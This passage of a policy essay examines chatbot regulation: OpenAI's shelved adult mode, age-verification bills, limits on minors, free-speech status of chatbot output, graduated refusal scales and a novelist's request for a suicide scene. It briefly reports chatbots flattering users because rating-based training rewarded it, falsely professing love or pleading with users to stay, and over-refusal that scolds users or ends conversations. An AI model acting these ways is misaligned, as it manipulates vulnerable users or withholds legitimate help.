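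OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December. In March 2026 it postponed the feature again, saying that other upgrades had priority but that it still believed in "treating adults like adults" (TechRadar, *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*). Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to internal and outside pressure, while TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* gives the company's explanation that it was refocusing on other products. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) found that the mode had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

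One argument for letting adults choose is that they can already buy an erotic novel or watch a brutal film without proving that they are of sound mind. Another is that a sexual story written by a chatbot involves no performer who could be exploited. Many people also value intimate conversations with a chatbot for their own sake, and a company that bans these conversations to protect a vulnerable minority treats everyone else as if they were vulnerable too.

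Critics reply that chatbots, unlike novels, adapt to their users and can ask them to stay. An adult's competence can also lapse. Jonathan Gavalas, whose family blames Gemini for his death, was 36, and Google could not have learned his state of mind from an age check. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teen version proves that OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. That goes too far, because a company can restrict something for 14-year-olds without believing that it harms 40-year-olds, as cinemas do with some films. But Elgan has a point about features that few adults would miss, such as a chatbot's claims to have feelings for them.

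Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that relationship-seeking chatbots can foster an unhealthy attachment in some adults, but no comparable trial appears to have tested erotica. There is therefore a reasonable case for preventing chatbots for adults from falsely claiming to love users or pleading with them to stay, but a much weaker case for making them refuse to write explicit stories. Crisis safeguards should apply to both romantic conversations and erotica.

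The practical objection to OpenAI's planned adult mode was stronger than the moral one, because the mode would have relied on the company's age prediction and let in every minor whom the system mistook for an adult. Adults who want erotica have alternatives in the meantime, such as Grok's "Spicy" mode. OpenAI's decision affects only what it sells, so it restricts adults much less than a law forbidding every company to offer such a mode would.

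### Whether age checks end anonymous use

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't say under their own name. A man worried about HIV or a woman planning to leave a violent husband may not ask at all if they must first upload a passport. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, made this argument against the CHAT Act, a bill in Congress that it said would "normalize showing a government ID for basic online speech". The magazine also warned that the bill defined chatbots broadly enough to cover customer-service bots and some video game characters, and that ID checks would push young people to unsafe foreign services.

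Age verification has support in both parties. The main purpose of another bill, the GUARD Act, is to require AI chatbots to verify users' ages (U.S. Senate, *To require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures*, 2026). Its cosponsors include the Republican Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat Richard Durbin. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill and reported it to the full Senate in May 2026.

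Supporters of age checks can answer that cryptographic proofs establish a person's age without revealing who they are. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, notes that parents, politicians of both parties and even pornography companies agree on the aim, which is that minors shouldn't have unfettered access to explicit material.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages, and accepted the burden this places on adults. Masnick and Gellis, of the technology blog Techdirt, had warned that such laws would spread beyond pornography. Several states have since extended age checks or parental consent to social media. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce one such law while the case against it continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado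 Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025).

Research on pornography laws partly supports the warning about foreign services. In 2025 David Lang and colleagues examined Google searches in American states that had introduced age checks. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a site that didn't comply rose by 48% and searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%. The data don't distinguish minors from adults who disliked the checks. Chatbot users might switch less readily because they would lose their saved history. But anyone with a good computer can run a downloadable model without an age check.

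The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with technology companies among its funders, proposes a compromise in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Parents could switch on a "child flag" in a phone's settings, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content for flagged users. Adults would not have to prove their age, and companies would collect no extra data.

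The flag protects only children whose parents switch it on. It would also shift much of the work to parents and the makers of operating systems, and away from the companies that help to fund ITIF. Still, it is a better starting point than checking the identity of everyone who opens a chatbot. An operator can combine the flag with age prediction and ask for proof of age only when the evidence conflicts or someone wants an explicit feature. Most adults could then stay anonymous, though prediction also reduces their privacy because the operator has to analyse how they behave.

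### Whether limits on minors cut teenagers off from help

In September 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a conflict between teenagers' safety and their privacy and freedom, and decided to put safety first, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). Teenagers who can't ask sensitive questions at home have the most to lose. A 15-year-old may want to know whether what her uncle does is abuse, or where she can get contraception, and a chatbot may be the first place she dares to ask.

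The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group funded mostly by individual donors, opposes the CHATBOT Act partly for such reasons. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026), EFF objects that Congress would prescribe a system of parental monitoring for families that take very different approaches to AI. ITIF, which also opposes blanket restrictions, calls the bill flawed but praises its emphasis on parents, whom it mostly sees as the solution.

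Bereaved families and child-safety groups argue that these objections underestimate the danger. Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana was 13 when she began using chatbots and died by suicide within a year, as McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*. They argue that a teenager can get facts about contraception from a clinic or a library, without a chatbot that pretends to be in love with her. Voluntary protection may not be enough. Common Sense Media's tests found that safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens weren't working as promised, according to Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. Although the group criticizes OpenAI, it has also worked with the company, and the two jointly backed a California ballot measure on children and AI in January 2026.

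Florida's attorney general went much further in September and asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors at all, Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reported. Teenagers kept off ChatGPT by such an order would no longer get its harmful replies, but they would also lose its homework help and its referrals to crisis lines.

No survey appears to show how many teenagers have failed to get help because a chatbot treated them as minors. The closest evidence comes from older web filters. In 2002 Caroline Richardson and colleagues tested products that schools and libraries used to block pornography. Moving from the least to the most restrictive settings raised the share of pornography blocked from 87% to 91%, but it raised the share of health sites blocked from 1.4% to 24%.

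Chatbots can judge context much better than those filters could, so the exact figures don't apply to them, but the lesson about strict settings probably does. It favours rules about how a chatbot treats a teenager over rules about which subjects it may discuss. A ban on sexual role-play withholds very little useful information from a 15-year-old, but a ban on discussing sex could stop her from describing abuse. Operators could test for this by publishing how often the chatbot gives minors a harmful reply and how often it fails to answer their reasonable questions about health, sexuality or violence at home.

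### Whether chatbot replies are protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits governments, so it doesn't stop OpenAI from refusing to write erotica, but it may stop a state from dictating what a chatbot can write. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually require a compelling reason and the narrowest workable means. Laws about product design generally face an easier test.

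Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that chatbot output is speech and that the alternative, letting the government decide what answers AI may give, is clearly worse. Barthold works for TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group funded by foundations and individual donors, takes a similar view. When Judge Conway declined in the Garcia case to hold that Character.AI's output was speech, FIRE asked her to allow an immediate appeal. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis of the issue "cursory". The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also disagreed with her in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025).

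Opponents of protecting chatbot output as speech reply that speech requires a speaker who intends to communicate. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) draws on a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, who described language models as stitching words together by probability without intending to communicate. It reports that Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project brought the Garcia suit, also argues against protection. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants courts to hold companies responsible for the harm their chatbots cause.

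Readers have rights even when a text has no speaker. Judge Conway held that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. A teenager has an interest in reading an explanation of depression, whether or not anyone meant it. Protecting chatbot output as speech would not make companies immune from liability, because the law punishes some speech, such as fraud.

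A Florida federal court may address the issue further. Plaintiffs in three suits claim that OpenAI shares responsibility for a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The widow of one victim responds that the First Amendment can't protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

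#### Where design ends and speech begins

Rulings on social media are the best guide to how courts might treat chatbot laws, but they conflict. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. He agreed that deciding which posts to forbid can be expressive, because it involves value judgements, but he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, uses a related argument to claim that states have room to regulate chatbots. It notes that the Supreme Court's main ruling on content moderation, *Moody v. NetChoice*, didn't cover algorithms that respond solely to what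 users do.

California's law also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. In February 2026 a federal court in Virginia blocked daily time limits for minors on social media because of the First Amendment, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026). A federal court in Colorado blocked compulsory health warnings in November 2025, but in June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its restrictions on minors. Courts may therefore still block a rule that is described as regulating "design".

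New York's ban on chatbots expressing personal opinions looks like the chatbot rule most vulnerable to legal challenge. It would stop a chatbot from telling a 15-year-old that *Emma* is funnier than *Jane Eyre*, which is hard to see as anything but a rule about content. A ban on chatbots falsely claiming to be human is easier to defend, because governments have long been able to punish commercial deception.

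Flattery falls somewhere in between. If a chatbot flatters users because training on their ratings rewarded it, its praise resembles the mirror. If the company wrote down what tone its chatbot should take and why, the praise looks more like a value judgement. Davila's reasoning could therefore, oddly, give a better constitutional defence to the company that thought harder about its chatbot's character.

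As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged a companion-chatbot statute in court, but the technology industry is challenging related laws. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include, according to Courthouse News, Amazon, Google, Meta, Snap and X, sued New York on 13 November over state-written warnings on websites. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, objects that the state is forcing services to act as its mouthpieces. NetChoice has also challenged New York's SAFE for Kids Act and a Vermont law (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). If its argument against the warnings succeeds, companies could also use it against required reminders that a chatbot is an AI, although a short factual statement is easier to justify than a disputed claim about health.

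A challenge to Adam's Law might include objections like those in California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a lobbying letter from the chamber and four trade groups about an earlier version of the bill. One of the four, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, represents companies such as Google and Meta. The groups argued that nobody could predict what would cause "severe" emotional harm to a hypothetical child, that some duties seemed to extend to adults, and that uncertainty might discourage companies from offering tools at all. The first complaint has some force, because a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old can react very differently to the same reply. But legislators can address it by defining particular harms more precisely, without abandoning the law.

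Courts are less sympathetic when a tool creates abuse of identifiable people. In September 2026 a federal judge refused a request from Musk's company xAI to block Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticised the judge for holding it against xAI that the company had waited almost three months to sue. Because the ruling rests partly on that delay, it doesn't settle whether such images are speech.

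### Matching the response to the evidence of danger

These disputes are sharpest when a chatbot can only answer or refuse. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead uses a five-step scale of responses. At the first step, the model answers fully. At the second, it holds something back but may offer a useful, safe alternative. At the third, it plainly refuses, and at the fourth, it refuses and dwells on policy. At the fifth, it shuts the user out by scolding them, refusing even safe related requests or ending the conversation.

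OpenAI adopted a similar idea for GPT-5 in August 2025. It trained the model to be as helpful as it safely could, whereas earlier training had taught models to decide whether to comply or refuse. Tests have to distinguish safe partial answers from refusals. A grader who follows the instructions in *Refuse without Refusal* might mark a partial answer as a refusal if it omits the one dangerous detail the user asked for. A company that trained only to lower its refusal rate could therefore end up with a model that provides that detail.

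Users can set some limits for themselves. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026), a study for the state's legislature, recommends protecting everyone from extreme harms, regulating design features instead of content, and combining privacy-respecting defaults with options that suit different users. An adult could turn off romantic language or set a nightly cut-off, much as gamblers can exclude themselves from a casino. A one-day delay before a loosened setting took effect would keep users from undoing, during a bad evening, a limit they had set when they felt better.

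The strictest measures, such as locking a user's account, need the strongest evidence. In April 2026 a California judge examined the danger to one woman and ordered OpenAI to keep her former boyfriend's account locked until a hearing on 6 May. She alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions, and he had recently left a mental health facility, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

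FIRE notes that a New York bill, S 5668, would shut down certain companion chatbots for 24 hours whenever they detected possible self-harm. Most people such a detector flags aren't at risk. People who are at risk would lose the conversation just after admitting they were in danger.

### A novelist who asks for a suicide scene

Suppose an adult novelist asks for a realistic scene in which her main character kills herself. Refusing would insult a serious writer, but providing every detail requested could give suicide instructions to someone who only claims to be writing a novel. A chatbot can use the conversation to decide how to respond.

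| What the conversation shows | What the chatbot does | What a genuine novelist loses |
|---|---|---|
| Plot, character and no sign of personal danger | Writes the scene, including the character's thoughts and her family's grief, but keeps the method vague | Very little |
| Questions about doses, materials or timing | Declines those details and keeps working on the scene | Some technical accuracy |
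| The character shares her job and recent divorce, or "she" becomes "I" | Asks whether any of this is about her, and mentions a crisis line | A moment's awkwardness |
| She writes that she intends to die and has the means | Stops the scene and responds to the crisis | The scene, until the danger has passed |

Some evidence supports leaving out the method even in fiction. In 1999 Keith Hawton and colleagues reported that hospital visits for self-poisoning rose by 17% in the first week after a British hospital drama showed an overdose, and by 9% in the second. Millions of people saw that episode, whereas only the novelist will see the chatbot's draft, but the chatbot will write such scenes for a great many people.

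This rule would exclude details that good novels contain, and some writers will object that vagueness is dishonest. A writer who needs those details can spend an afternoon consulting a doctor or a library. If someone in crisis faces the same delay, the worst of the crisis might pass in that time.

The novelist should also have some control. If she says that the divorce is based on her sister's and that she is fine, the chatbot can accept her answer and return to the chapter, asking again only if something new suggests danger. She could also mark the project as fiction to hide the crisis banner. That setting shouldn't unlock information about methods, because anyone can switch it on, including someone using a novel as a pretext to get instructions.
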